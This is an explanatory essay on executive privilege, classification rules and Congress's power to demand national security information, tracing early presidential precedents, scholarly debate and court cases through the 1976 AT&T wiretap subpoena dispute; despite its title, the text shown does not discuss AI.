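# Can the President Withhold National Security Secrets from Congress? Executive Privilege, State Secrets and a Classified AGI Project

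## What does a president claim when refusing Congress a secret?

US presidents who refuse to give Congress a secret claim executive privilege, a constitutional right to withhold certain information from Congress and the courts. Congress claims a power to investigate, including a right to the papers and testimony it needs. The two branches regularly quarrel over documents because the president controls most of the government's secret information, while Congress writes the laws, supplies the money and investigates how the departments use both. The Constitution mentions neither executive privilege nor a power to investigate, so presidents infer their right from the grant of "executive power" and the command of the armed forces, and Congress infers its own from the grant of "legislative powers". The Supreme Court has recognised both, but it has never decided which prevails when a president refuses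 a committee's demand for national security secrets.

When officials refuse to give a committee a document, they may say that it is classified, that it contains confidential advice, or that its release would endanger the country. These reasons rest on different bodies of law, and the most common one, that the document is classified, is probably the weakest.

### How information becomes secret

Classified information is government information that an executive order or a statute restricts to approved people because its release could harm national security. Most of it is classified under an executive order, a written directive from the president to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's nonpartisan research office, describes the current order, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, in a manual on oversight. The president, the vice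 president, agency heads and officials the president designates may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. The information must concern a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence sources, foreign relations, or science and technology bearing on national security. The official must also identify the harm a leak could cause. Expected "damage" makes the information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law or to avoid embarrassment.

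Further controls restrict access within those levels. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) comes from delicate intelligence sources or methods, and readers need separate approval to see it. Special access programmes impose stricter safeguards than the classification level alone requires.

Presidents regard this system as an exercise of their own constitutional power. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, argued in the late 1980s that Article II of the Constitution gives the president authority to classify information and control access to it, even if Congress has not granted that authority.

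Nuclear secrets are the main exception. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which revised the definition, still governs it. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding to classify it. Because the category is set by statute, a president cannot abolish it by rewriting an executive order.

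### Who in Congress may see it

An executive branch employee who wants to read a classified document needs a favourable decision on trustworthiness (normally a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the contents. Members of Congress go through no clearance process, because the executive branch presumes them trustworthy as holders of a constitutional office. It still expects them to have a need to know, and the branches disagree about who judges that. Under Congress's rules, the congressional office concerned decides, while the executive branch leaves the decision to the agency where the information originated, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, a guide from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

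The executive branch's position comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office that writes legal opinions for the president and the agencies. The executive branch treats these opinions as binding, but they do not bind Congress or the courts. *Access to Classified Information* (1996) came about in a typical way. Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, had disclosed classified information to a member of Congress, and a panel was considering whether he should have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The CIA's general counsel sent OLC the panel's legal questions, including whether a cleared employee could decide, without asking anyone, that a member needed to know something.

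OLC answered thirteen days later that the employee could not. It reasoned that the president has "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over national security information in the executive branch, including its release to Congress, so someone acting for the president must decide whether to release it. OLC took this argument from a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court in a case that the courts closed without settling the constitutional question. The opinion is therefore much better evidence of the executive branch's view than of the law. The dispute resumed in 1998 over a bill on intelligence whistleblowers, when the Justice Department maintained that the president must be able to determine how and when such information reaches members of Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee heard in reply that exclusive presidential control over evidence of misconduct contradicted nearly two hundred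 years of precedent.

Unlike members, congressional staff need clearances, and both chambers limit how many aides can hold them. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) gives the current limits as two cleared aides for each House member and, with some exceptions, two for each senator. Aides in a House member's personal office cannot have SCI access. These limits matter because members rely on staff to read long technical files. In 2019, POGO found, only 37 senators had staff who could read SCI. In 2017, the executive branch had 1.19 million people with Top Secret clearances and access to classified material.

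Congress has its own rules for protecting the classified information it receives, and each chamber runs a security office. The House keeps Top Secret documents only in specially certified secure rooms, and its members swear an oath not to disclose classified information without the chamber's authority. Senators swear no such oath, though their cleared staff sign nondisclosure agreements. Some members also get more access than others. The House intelligence committee can refuse to show a document to a member who isn't on the committee, or offer a briefing instead. For some covert operations, the president may notify only the "Gang of Eight", the two party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee.

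These arrangements weaken the objection that sharing a secret with Congress amounts to making it public. Federal courts have rejected a similar argument about ordinary confidentiality laws, holding that a statute against public disclosure does not by itself justify withholding documents from Congress.

### What a congressional demand rests on

The leading case on Congress's power to investigate is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was examining why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people after Teapot Dome, a scandal over bribes for leases on naval oil reserves. The committee demanded testimony from his brother Mally, a private citizen, who refused. A lower court sided with Mally because it thought the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It called the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate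 auxiliary to the legislative function". Congress can pass laws about how the Justice Department works, so the Court presumed the senators wanted the facts for that purpose.

The same reasoning limits the power. An investigation must have a legislative purpose, meaning that it must concern a subject on which Congress could legislate or otherwise properly act. Congress may not investigate a private person's affairs just to expose them, or conduct a criminal trial. The Congressional Research Service describes the test as otherwise generous. A committee need not have a bill in mind, judges do not examine its members' motives, and inquiries into waste or corruption in a department qualify. Courts look harder when a committee wants the president's personal papers, as the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020). A secret programme that Congress pays for should easily pass the ordinary test,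 so a president who wants to resist an inquiry into it would have to rely mainly on privilege.

The House and Senate investigate mostly through committees of members, each assigned a field such as the armed forces or intelligence. Committees get most of what they want by asking. When that fails, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, on matters within its field. A member acting alone has no such power. Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena without the other party's agreement. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without the consent of the senior minority member. Since 2021, House rules have expressly listed the president and vice president among the people committees may subpoena.

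Officials and private citizens must comply with a valid congressional subpoena unless a privilege or another legal justification excuses them. If they refuse, the House or Senate can seek a prosecution or a court order.

### A marking, a privilege and a rule of evidence

The Congressional Research Service concludes that classification alone likely gives an agency no legal basis for refusing to give a committee information. Executive Order 13526 contains no instructions about disclosure to Congress, and the Service finds no other law that restricts congressional access to classified material. Classification does give the agency practical reasons to negotiate over where members read a document and who accompanies them.

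Executive privilege is a claim to withhold particular information in response to a particular demand. Under the executive branch's own practice, the president must authorise the claim. The privilege can cover an unclassified note, and many classified documents would not qualify for it. The state-secrets privilege, by contrast, is a rule of evidence that lets the government keep information out of a court case when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit between private citizens and the government in which Congress took no part.

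| | Classification marking | Executive privilege | State-secrets privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | An authorised official | The president | The head of a department |
| Legal source | Executive order, or the Atomic Energy Act | The separation of powers, by inference; common law for some parts | The law of evidence, with a disputed constitutional element |
| Where it applies | Wherever people handle the information | Demands from Congress, courts and prosecutors | Lawsuits |
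| Effect | Limits who may read, store and share the information | Offers a legal reason to refuse the demand | Removes evidence from the case, and sometimes ends it |

### The parts of executive privilege

The executive branch tends to speak of a single executive privilege when it answers Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes a group of separate privileges, which differ in origin and strength:

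- National security and diplomatic secrets include military plans, negotiations with other governments and the identities of intelligence sources. Judges have traditionally deferred most to this claim, though mainly in disputes where the party seeking the information was not Congress. The executive branch often calls it the "state secrets privilege" too, which is one reason people confuse it with the courtroom rule.
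- The presidential communications privilege covers confidential advice and decision-making involving the president and close advisers. It extends to some messages that never reached the president, if advisers wrote them in preparing their advice. A federal appeals court held in 1974 that Congress can overcome it by showing that the material is "demonstrably critical" to a committee's work.
- The deliberative process privilege protects debate inside agencies before they reach a decision. It does not protect plain facts, which an agency must separate out and release where it reasonably can. Congress can overcome it more easily, and it disappears when there is reason to believe that officials committed misconduct.
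- The law enforcement privilege covers the files of open investigations and sometimes of closed ones. The executive branch traces it to the president's duty to carry out the laws. Congressional committees have called it a policy of the Justice Department with no constitutional standing.
- Legal advice is the remaining category. Executive branch lawyers commonly claim it as part of executive privilege. The Congressional Research Service treats the confidentiality of lawyer and client separately, as a common-law protection that committees may accept or reject at their own discretion.

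Committees generally insist on the distinctions, with good reason. If an agency can group its internal emails with war plans, the emails gain protection they would not have on their own. Congress has usually read the privilege narrowly, as covering little beyond presidential, national security and diplomatic communications.

### One memorandum, several claims

Suppose the Senate Armed Services Committee subpoenas a one-page memorandum stamped Secret. The memorandum reports the technical finding that a new missile-warning satellite mistakes some civilian rocket launches for attacks. It also contains the national security adviser's advice that the president tell allies nothing until the spring, and the name of the foreign engineer who supplied the data.

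The stamp governs how people store and carry the memorandum. It gives the White House no good legal ground for refusing the committee.

The president would have to claim a national security secret to withhold the finding because of what it reveals. The deliberative process privilege would not help, since the finding is a fact. White House lawyers would also argue that the presidential communications privilege covers the whole page because it went to the president. They would have some support, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1997 that this privilege covers entire documents, including the facts in them. But the privilege protects only the communication, so the committee can still seek the underlying fact from other sources. The engineers who tested the satellite presumably wrote their own report, which the committee can subpoena from the Defense Department. The national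 security claim would then be the only ground for withholding it.

The presidential communications privilege covers the adviser's recommendation, and would even if it contained nothing secret. If one Pentagon official had sent the same advice to another about a decision for the department to make, the weaker deliberative process privilege would apply instead.

The president's national security claim is strongest when the secret is the engineer's name. Disclosing it could get someone killed, and a committee studying a faulty satellite seldom needs to know who reported the fault.

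The claims would change again if an injured contractor sued the government and asked for the memorandum as evidence. The secretary of defense could then assert the state-secrets privilege over the finding and the name. The government would still need the presidential communications privilege to protect any confidential advice that would not be dangerous to reveal.

Most such disputes end in accommodation, a negotiated compromise in which the president gives Congress partial access and Congress drops the dispute. The committee might read the finding in a secure room, accept a copy with the engineer's name blacked out, and settle for a spoken summary of the advice, though no law requires it to accept any of those terms.

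## Where in the Constitution and early practice do the two sides find their claims?

Both branches argue from powers that the Constitution lists for other purposes, and from what presidents and Congresses did after 1789. Presidents claimed some discretion over secrets almost from the start, but they used it more sparingly than later presidents' lawyers have suggested.

### The text

Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power, command of the armed forces, and the power to negotiate treaties and to appoint and receive ambassadors. Defenders of the privilege argue that a commander must be able to keep plans secret and a negotiator to promise foreign governments confidentiality, and that the head of a branch must control what its employees disclose. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly from the president's command of the armed forces in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*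 (1988), though that case concerned a worker's security clearance, not a demand from Congress.

The diplomatic argument often relies on John Marshall's statement to the House in 1800 that the president was the "sole organ" of the nation in its external relations. The Supreme Court used the phrase in 1936 to suggest a very broad presidential power over foreign affairs. Fisher (2008), in *Congressional Access to National Security Information*, notes that Marshall was defending President John Adams for handing a murder suspect to Britain under an extradition treaty, so Adams was carrying out a policy that a president and the Senate had already made together. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that the 1936 opinion suggested at most that a president might act abroad without Congress's authority, not that he might defy a statute. The phrase is a weak basis for refusing Congress information,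 because being the only official who speaks to foreign governments does not make the president the only one entitled to know what they discussed.

Congress points to Article I, which gives it the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces. Money can leave the Treasury only if Congress appropriates it. The Necessary and Proper Clause also lets Congress pass laws for carrying out the powers of "any Department or Officer" of the government, as well as its own. Members can hardly use these powers sensibly without knowing what the armed forces and diplomats are doing. Executive branch lawyers once accepted that Congress needed such information. Attorney General Caleb Cushing advised department heads in 1854 that Congress could "at all times call on them for information" about their official duties.

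The word "secrecy" appears once in the Constitution, in a clause about Congress. Each chamber must publish a journal of its proceedings, "excepting such Parts as may in their Judgment require Secrecy". Congress's supporters infer that the framers could have written a secrecy power for the president and chose not to. The clause also shows that the framers expected Congress to hold secrets. Defenders of the privilege can reply that a legislature normally works in public and so needed an express exception, while generals and diplomats did not need one. In a 1796 debate quoted in The Panorama's *Safeguarding Secrecy* (2020), Representative Nathaniel Smith of Connecticut similarly argued that the legislature and the executive differed greatly in how much publicity they owed. The journal clause settles little by itself, since it does not address what a president may keep from Congress.

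### St. Clair's defeat and the letters from France

In November 1791 Native American forces destroyed an army under General Arthur St. Clair in the Ohio country. *Congressional Access to Executive Branch Information* (Fisher 2001) reports that 657 of the 1,400 soldiers died and 271 were wounded. The House voted 35 to 21 against having President George Washington investigate, and appointed its own committee with power to call for "persons, papers, and records". When the committee asked the secretary of war for his papers, Washington called the cabinet together to decide how to answer.

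According to Thomas Jefferson's notes, the cabinet concluded that the House could investigate and ask for papers, and that the president should hand over those that "the public good would permit" and refuse any whose disclosure "would injure the public". It also concluded that the House should address its request to the president, because he controlled the departments and their files. The cabinet then agreed that none of the papers needed to be withheld. The House sent a new request to Washington, who produced everything.

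Justice Department lawyers cite this episode for the discretion that the cabinet claimed, and Fisher (2009), in *Congressional Access to National Security Information*, cites it for the result. Both describe it accurately. Jefferson and Alexander Hamilton, who agreed on little, both thought a president could refuse. But Washington never used the discretion, so the episode cannot show that Congress accepted a refusal. The cabinet's standard was also narrow. Fisher stresses that it required an injury to the public, and that embarrassment to the president would not qualify. Sofaer (1977), in *Executive Power and the Control of Information*, adds in the presidency's favour that the House's second request covered only papers "of a public nature", and that later requests routinely included wording that let the president withhold some material.

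Presidents have better support in a quieter dispute of 1794. The Senate asked for the correspondence of Gouverneur Morris, the American minister to France, and its resolution contained no such wording. Washington sent the letters but told the senators that he had left out "those particulars" he judged he should not communicate. Sofaer found the cuts marked in the archives, and they were mostly passages in which Morris assessed France's leaders, often rudely. The Senate did not pursue the matter.

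Here a president openly withheld diplomatic information from the Senate, which shares the treaty power, and the Senate acquiesced. Fisher answers that the senators could have used their power over funds and appointments to press for more. They could have, but having that power does not show that they thought the omission was unlawful.

Early presidents also shared much in confidence. In 1793 Washington sent both chambers secret letters about ransoming Americans held in Algiers, and the House debated them behind closed doors. John Adams gave Congress the coded dispatches of 1798, in which American envoys reported that French agents had demanded a bribe. He left out only some names and a few descriptions. Jefferson, as president, put the sensitive parts of one set of treaty papers in a separate confidential packet and asked the House to return it after reading. All three presidents treated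 disclosure to Congress as different from publication. But Jefferson also kept many "private" diplomatic letters out of the official files, and so out of Congress's reach.

### The Jay Treaty papers

Executive branch lawyers cite the Jay Treaty dispute of 1796 more than any other early precedent. John Jay had negotiated a treaty with Britain that accepted unpopular restrictions on American trade, contrary to his instructions. Washington gave the Senate all the papers, including the embarrassing ones, and it approved the treaty in secret session. The House had no vote on approval, but Washington needed it to appropriate $90,000 to carry out the treaty. The House voted 62 to 37 to request Jay's instructions and the related correspondence, except for papers that were improper to disclose because of a continuing negotiation.

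Washington refused on March 30, 1796, in a *Message to the House of Representatives* reproduced by the American Presidency Project. He argued that negotiations often depend on secrecy and that disclosure could do harm even after they end. But his main argument was that the House had no role in making treaties, so the papers could serve none of its purposes "except that of an impeachment", which its resolution had not mentioned. He added that the Senate had already received every paper. Sofaer found that Washington left out a passage in the secretary of state's earlier draft that claimed a general discretion over when and how to answer requests for information.

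The executive branch usually holds that Washington established that a president may keep national security information from Congress. Fisher calls this a misconception, and the facts largely support him. The Senate had the papers, and a House committee had inspected them. The committee's chairman, Edward Livingston, proposed the request himself. One representative said that any member could have read the papers during a ten-week period. Livingston's allies probably wanted publicity more than information, and Washington's side had reason to fear publicity. Hamilton, by then a private citizen, advised Washington that publishing Jay's instructions would do the administration no credit.

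The precedent still has some force despite Fisher's account. Washington refused a formal demand from a chamber that was about to vote on money, and every cabinet member told him he could refuse even a proper request. The House today could not count on the Senate to share what a president had withheld.

The House replied with two resolutions, each adopted 57 to 35. They asserted its right to decide whether to carry out treaties that need legislation, and its right to request information without stating a purpose. James Madison defended them in his *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty* (1796). He said he would have been little inclined to criticise a refusal based simply on the contents of the papers, because the executive was "the competent though a responsible judge within his own department". But he objected that Washington had also judged what the House needed for its work. Presidents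 can fairly cite Madison to support withholding papers as dangerous, but he did not think a president could withhold them as irrelevant.

The House then approved the money, 51 to 48. Fisher infers that Washington would have shared the papers more widely if a few votes had gone the other way. That seems likely, but the House did not test it by refusing the money.

### Polk's secret payments

In April 1846 the House asked President James Polk to account for secret payments made while Daniel Webster was secretary of state, especially any that concerned the disputed boundary between Maine and British territory. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had accused Webster of using secret funds to corrupt the press. The money came from a diplomatic fund, and an 1810 statute, modelled on one from 1790, let a president certify the amount spent without revealing its purpose. Polk's predecessor,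 John Tyler, had certified $5,460 in this way.

In his *Special Message to the House of Representatives*, Polk refused to open the accounts. He argued that the statute left the choice between secrecy and disclosure to the president in office at the time, and that Tyler had already made it. If one president exposed another's payments, he warned, nobody could trust a promise of secrecy again. He added that "If Congress disapprove the policy of the law, they may repeal its provisions." But he conceded that in an impeachment the House could reach "the most secret recesses of the executive departments" and compel officials to produce every paper.

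Presidents' lawyers can cite Polk for the practical need to protect secret agents. But his message is a poor precedent for a constitutional privilege, because he was enforcing a secrecy rule that Congress had written and could change. The rule also shielded misconduct. A scholar found the papers in 1970, and Stephen Knott's introduction to Polk's message reports that they proved Webster guilty of some of the charges.

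### Eisenhower's letter

The phrase "executive privilege" came into common use only under President Dwight Eisenhower. In the spring of 1954 a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on a feud between the Army and Senator Joseph McCarthy, who had been investigating alleged communists in the Army. McCarthy wanted to know what officials had said to one another about stopping his investigations.

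In his *Letter to the Secretary of Defense Directing Him To Withhold Certain Information* of May 17, Eisenhower (1954) told the secretary to forbid Defense Department employees to testify or produce documents about advice they had given one another. They could still describe direct dealings between the main figures in the dispute and the subcommittee's members or staff. Eisenhower's reason was that officials must be able to speak candidly. He mentioned the nation's safety only in a general remark about what earlier presidents had withheld, so the letter adds little to the case for withholding military secrets. It is a precedent for protecting internal advice, and a remarkably broad one, because it covered a whole department regardless of what its documents contained.

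Eisenhower released the letter with a memorandum by Attorney General Herbert Brownell. Brownell claimed that the courts had "uniformly" recognised an "uncontrolled discretion" to withhold papers in the public interest, although the Supreme Court had never ruled on a refusal to Congress. One of his precedents was Washington's message of 1796, from which he cited Washington's assurance that he had never been disposed to withhold information that either chamber could require "as a right". This is an odd choice, because it implies that Congress has a right to some information.

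### Is the privilege a myth?

Raoul Berger, a legal historian, thought presidents had invented executive privilege. He told a Senate hearing in 1973 that it rested on "unproven assertions by the executive branch", and he called it a "constitutional myth" in the title of a 1974 book. Berger argued that Parliament had an unrestricted power to examine the conduct of ministers, and that the framers gave Congress the same power without giving the president any right to refuse. *The Seedlings for the Forest* (1974), a review by a Yale law professor, objected that Berger treated the framers' specific expectations as the only source of constitutional law. Events in the 1790s also weaken Berger's argument. Washington's cabinet claimed a discretion to refuse in 1792, and Madison, a leading framer, accepted a version of it four years later. In July 1974, after Berger's book appeared, the Supreme Court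 held in *United States v. Nixon* that the privilege has a constitutional basis.

The law professor Saikrishna Prakash questions executive privilege on the basis of the Constitution's text and original meaning in *A Critical Comment on the Constitutionality of Executive Privilege* (1999) and *Not a Single Privilege Is Annexed to His Character* (2020). The Constitution protects members of Congress from having to answer elsewhere for their speeches and debates. The only comparable protection it gives the president is a salary that Congress cannot change during the term. On that reading, a president who needs a privilege should get it from a statute. Prakash does see a practical case for the privilege. Fisher quotes him as writing that national security considerations "strongly bolster the case for an executive privilege", but disagrees with him on that point.

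Mark Rozell, a political scientist, considers the privilege real but limited. In an essay hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he responds to Berger and Prakash that every president since Washington has exercised some form of it, whatever they called it, and that the useful question is how to balance it against the needs of Congress and the public. This fits the record better than Berger's view does, but "some form" covers actions as different as Washington's cuts to the Morris letters and Polk's reliance on a statute. The practice shows that presidents have sometimes refused to share information, but it doesn't show that Congress had to accept those refusals.

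The broadest defence of the privilege has come from the executive branch. Attorney General Richard Kleindienst maintained in 1973 that a president may withhold any information from Congress or the courts if the president believes disclosure would impair the office's functions. According to the annotated Constitution reproduced in Chan Robles' *The Presidential Aegis*, he extended this claim to information held by any federal employee. Hamilton made a more persuasive argument in 1796, when he warned Washington that letting either chamber call for every confidential communication as a matter of course would be "fatal to the Negotiating Power". That is a good reason to keep some secrets, but it does not explain why the president alone should decide which, especially when Congress can read papers in confidence.

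Vicki Divoll, who worked as a lawyer for the CIA and then for the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues in *The "Full Access Doctrine"* that Congress's right to information is strongest in intelligence matters, because reporters and interest groups cannot watch secret programmes and Congress has to do it without them. Shaub (2020), in *The Executive's Privilege*, takes a position between hers and Kleindienst's. He would allow a president to withhold specific information after finding that its disclosure to Congress would cause a concrete, identifiable harm. This test is close to the one Washington's cabinet applied in 1792, and it would rule out Eisenhower's blanket instruction.

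### How much can practice settle?

The Supreme Court treats long practice as evidence of what the Constitution means. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), it relied heavily on past practice to interpret the president's power to fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. Practice carries the most weight when one branch has acted openly and consistently and the other has accepted it. Justice Felix Frankfurter's well-known 1952 version of the test required a practice to be systematic, unbroken and never questioned.

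The early precedents nearly meet that standard for the modest claim that Congress may ask for anything relevant to its work and a president may withhold particulars whose disclosure would do harm. They fall well short of it for the claim that a president's refusal ends the matter. Washington withheld nothing in 1792. In 1794 the Senate did not contest the withholding, but it may have agreed with it or simply not cared about the withheld material, which was rude remarks about French politicians. In 1796 Washington refused papers that the Senate already had, and in 1846 Polk invited Congress to change the law. Washington and Polk both accepted that an impeachment would be different.

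In *Executive Privilege*, Archibald Cox (1974), who had demanded President Richard Nixon's tapes as the first Watergate special prosecutor, judged that the president's duty to inform Congress had remained uncertain from Washington's time until the *Nixon* decision. The two branches had settled nearly all their disputes by bargaining, which left few binding precedents. Madison expected as much in 1796. He told the House, without mentioning the courts, that if the branches disagreed about their powers they could negotiate, wait for the voters to decide at an election, or amend the Constitution.

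## What have courts decided when Congress demanded the information?

Judges stayed out of these disputes between Congress and presidents for almost 180 years. The first lawsuit over a president's refusal to obey a congressional subpoena began in 1973, during the Watergate scandal. Federal judges have decided only a few such cases since. One of them, about FBI wiretaps, involved national security secrets, and it never reached the Supreme Court.

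### A criminal trial and the president's tapes

The Supreme Court's main decision on executive privilege, *United States v. Nixon* (1974), concerned a special prosecutor's subpoena, not a demand from Congress. The prosecutor sought recordings of President Nixon's conversations as evidence for the trial of seven former White House and campaign officials. Nixon's lawyers argued that courts could not review a president's claim of privilege, and that even if they could, the privilege should defeat this subpoena.

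The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments, 8 to 0. It agreed that presidents have a constitutional privilege, because they and their advisers must be able to discuss unpopular options frankly. But it called the privilege "presumptive", meaning that a judge must start by treating the conversation as privileged, and the prosecutor can overcome this by showing a specific need for it. If the need is strong enough, the judge examines the material in private and releases only the relevant parts. Nixon had relied on a general interest in confidentiality. The justices doubted that advisers would become less candid because a criminal court might occasionally want their words, and they thought a prosecution could collapse without the evidence.

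Two other passages matter more to Congress than the result does. In one, the Court pointed out that Nixon had not claimed that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets. It said judges had traditionally shown presidents "the utmost deference" on such secrets. Executive branch lawyers rely heavily on that remark, but it does not bind later courts because the Court did not need it to decide the case. The Court cited two cases in support, one about an airline's overseas routes and the other *Reynolds*, the 1953 decision on the state-secrets privilege. Congress was not seeking information in either case.

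The second passage is a footnote in which the Court said it was not weighing the president's interest in confidentiality against "congressional demands for information", or considering the president's interest in protecting state secrets. A committee's subpoena for a national security secret raises both issues.

### A Senate committee asks for five conversations

Two months before that decision, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on a congressional subpoena for some of Nixon's tapes. Its rulings carry special weight because most lawsuits between Congress and the executive branch begin there.

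The Senate committee investigating Watergate learned in July 1973 that Nixon had recorded his conversations. It subpoenaed the tapes of five conversations with John Dean, his former counsel. Nixon refused, and a judge dismissed the committee's lawsuit because no statute gave the court power to hear it. Congress passed such a statute that December, and the committee tried again.

In *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities v. Richard M. Nixon* (1974), the committee lost its bid for the president's tapes. Chief Judge David Bazelon held that a president's conversations are presumptively privileged against Congress too, and that a committee can overcome the presumption only by showing that the material is "demonstrably critical to the responsible fulfillment" of its functions. He rejected the committee's argument that evidence of crimes by the president was enough to defeat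 the privilege. He considered instead what function the committee was performing and how badly it needed the tapes to perform it.

The outcome depended largely on timing. The House Judiciary Committee, which was considering whether to impeach Nixon, already had copies of all five tapes, so giving the Senate committee a second set would add little to Congress's oversight. Nixon had also published edited transcripts. The Senate committee also wanted the tapes to help it write better campaign laws, but Bazelon did not think it needed the exact words for that. A grand jury needs the recording to decide whether a witness lied about a conversation, while legislators mostly predict what a law will do and often act on conflicting testimony. The committee could not name a legislative decision that depended on the tapes.

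This reasoning is fairly persuasive for a few old conversations that another committee already has, but much less so for a secret programme that is still running. Members who must decide whether to fund the programme need to know what it does, and they may have no other way to find out. Bazelon also considered only the confidentiality of presidential conversations, so he had no reason to decide whether "demonstrably critical" is the right test for a technical report or an intelligence file that a president considers dangerous to release. The government can argue that the danger calls for a test at least as strict. Congress can reply that the test exists to protect candid advice, which a factual report does not contain.

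### The FBI's letters to the telephone company

The leading case on a committee's demand for national security secrets began two years later. A House subcommittee chaired by John Moss, a California Democrat, was investigating the government's use of warrantless wiretaps, which it justified on national security grounds. The subcommittee's members wanted to know whether officials had abused this power and whether Congress should limit it.

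The FBI needed help from the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) to run the wiretaps. For each one, an agent delivered a letter asking the local telephone company to lease the FBI a line, at the usual commercial rate, from the target's location to a listening post. In the letter, the FBI identified the line to tap, often by telephone number or address, and told the company to keep the request secret. Philip Buchen (1976) sent President Gerald Ford a memorandum, *Assertion of Executive Privilege by You and Authorization to Bring Action*, with an enclosed FBI count of 748 such letters since the start of 1966.

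The subpoena of June 22, 1976 demanded all the request letters held by AT&T and its 24 operating companies. It also covered older records, company policies and ten years of internal papers about national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to hand everything over.

The administration objected that a complete set of letters would show foreign governments whom the United States had been watching and, by omission, whom it had missed. A hostile intelligence service could work out which of its agents and safe houses remained undetected. It might also identify the informants who had exposed the others, and some of those informants could be killed. Nobody seriously disputed that publication would do harm, but the two sides disagreed about how likely documents in the subcommittee's hands were to become public.

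### The offers of July 1976

The Justice Department suggested that the subcommittee take different documents, the memoranda on which the attorney general had relied in approving each wiretap. These explained why the government wanted the wiretap, so they were more useful to the subcommittee than the letters. By July 20 the negotiators had a written draft, which would have worked as follows:

1. AT&T would list the dates of its letters, and the FBI would sort the wiretaps into "domestic" and "foreign intelligence".
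2. The subcommittee would begin with two years, 1972 and 1975.
3. For domestic wiretaps, it would receive the memoranda almost complete.
4. For foreign intelligence wiretaps, its staff would choose a sample and read edited copies at the FBI. General descriptions, such as "Middle Eastern diplomat", would replace names, and the copies would state whether the target was an American citizen.
5. Three aides with security clearances would compare some of the edited copies with the originals and take notes. They could reveal the targets' names only to Moss.

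The deal broke down over the fifth step. The subcommittee was investigating whether officials had misused the national security label, so it did not want to rely on them to say which wiretaps deserved it. But the aides' notes would become House records, which House rules would let any of the 435 members read. The White House was still worried even though two of the three aides had previously worked for the FBI or the CIA. Buchen warned Ford that the draft still gave the subcommittee access to sensitive sources and methods. He also recorded Ford's objection that a department should not sign a formal agreement with a subcommittee.

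The White House then offered to let Moss inspect the originals without the aides. The subcommittee refused. Ford made his last offer in one of two letters the White House (1976) sent on July 22. The aides could read the edited copies, and if they doubted the editing, the attorney general would compare the copies with the originals and certify the result. If that did not satisfy them, they could appeal to Ford.

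In the other letter, Ford declared that AT&T had acted as an agent of the government and that he had instructed it to refuse the subpoena. He had made a similar claim that year when another House subcommittee subpoenaed telegraph companies. Moss rejected the offer the same day, complaining that it was a retreat from the draft of two days earlier. He called the company's relationship with the Justice Department "a totally neutral fact" that could not override Congress's constitutional powers. AT&T decided it had to obey the subpoena despite Ford's instruction. The Justice Department therefore sued the company that day, and a judge temporarily barred AT&T from complying.

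The government had some reason to fear a leak. Earlier in 1976 the *Village Voice*, a New York newspaper, had published a secret report by a House committee, and the judge brought this up at the hearing. Moss was furious and replied that nobody yet knew whether Congress or the executive branch had leaked it, and that his own subcommittee had more than half a million subpoenaed documents and had leaked none.

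### The district court defers to Ford

On July 30, 1976, District Judge Oliver Gasch made the order against AT&T permanent in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* He treated the case as a conflict between Congress and the president because stopping AT&T had the same effect as cancelling the subpoena, although the government had presented the suit as an ordinary attempt to stop a company from releasing papers.

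Gasch accepted that the subcommittee was conducting a legitimate investigation. Moss claimed that this settled the case, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from answering in court for their legislative acts. Gasch thought the courts could still weigh the subcommittee's need against the president's reasons for secrecy. He found that the letters would help the subcommittee little beyond confirming what was in the memoranda, which Ford had offered in edited form.

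The judge gave "great weight" to Ford's judgement that the risk was unacceptable and made no independent estimate of the danger. He concluded that the executive branch should make any final decision about how much risk to accept. A judge who questions Congress's need but accepts the president's account of the danger will seldom rule for Congress, so the subcommittee had little chance of winning.

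### The appeals court asks for a settlement

The House voted in August to let Moss represent it in the case and gave him $50,000 for lawyers. The D.C. Circuit issued its first opinion in December 1976. In *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Judge Harold Leventhal (1976) declined to decide who was right but explained the flaws in both sides' broadest arguments.

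The House and the Justice Department each claimed the final say. The House relied on *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), in which the Supreme Court had refused to let a private organisation block a Senate subpoena for its bank records. Leventhal thought the rule might be different when the objection came from another branch of government. The Justice Department argued that once a judge found any risk to national security, the judge had to defer to the president. Leventhal answered that in the foreign affairs cases the department cited, the presidents had acted under statutes, and that those cases did not require judges to defer when doing so would obstruct Congress. He also observed that arguing that courts should leave foreign affairs to the elected branches would do little to help the department, because AT&T would obey the subpoena if the judges withdrew.

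Leventhal described the power to keep national security secrets as one that the legislative and executive branches typically exercise together. The Office of Legal Counsel later took the sharply different view that the president has unimpeded authority over such information. But Leventhal left open how far a president could use the power against Congress.

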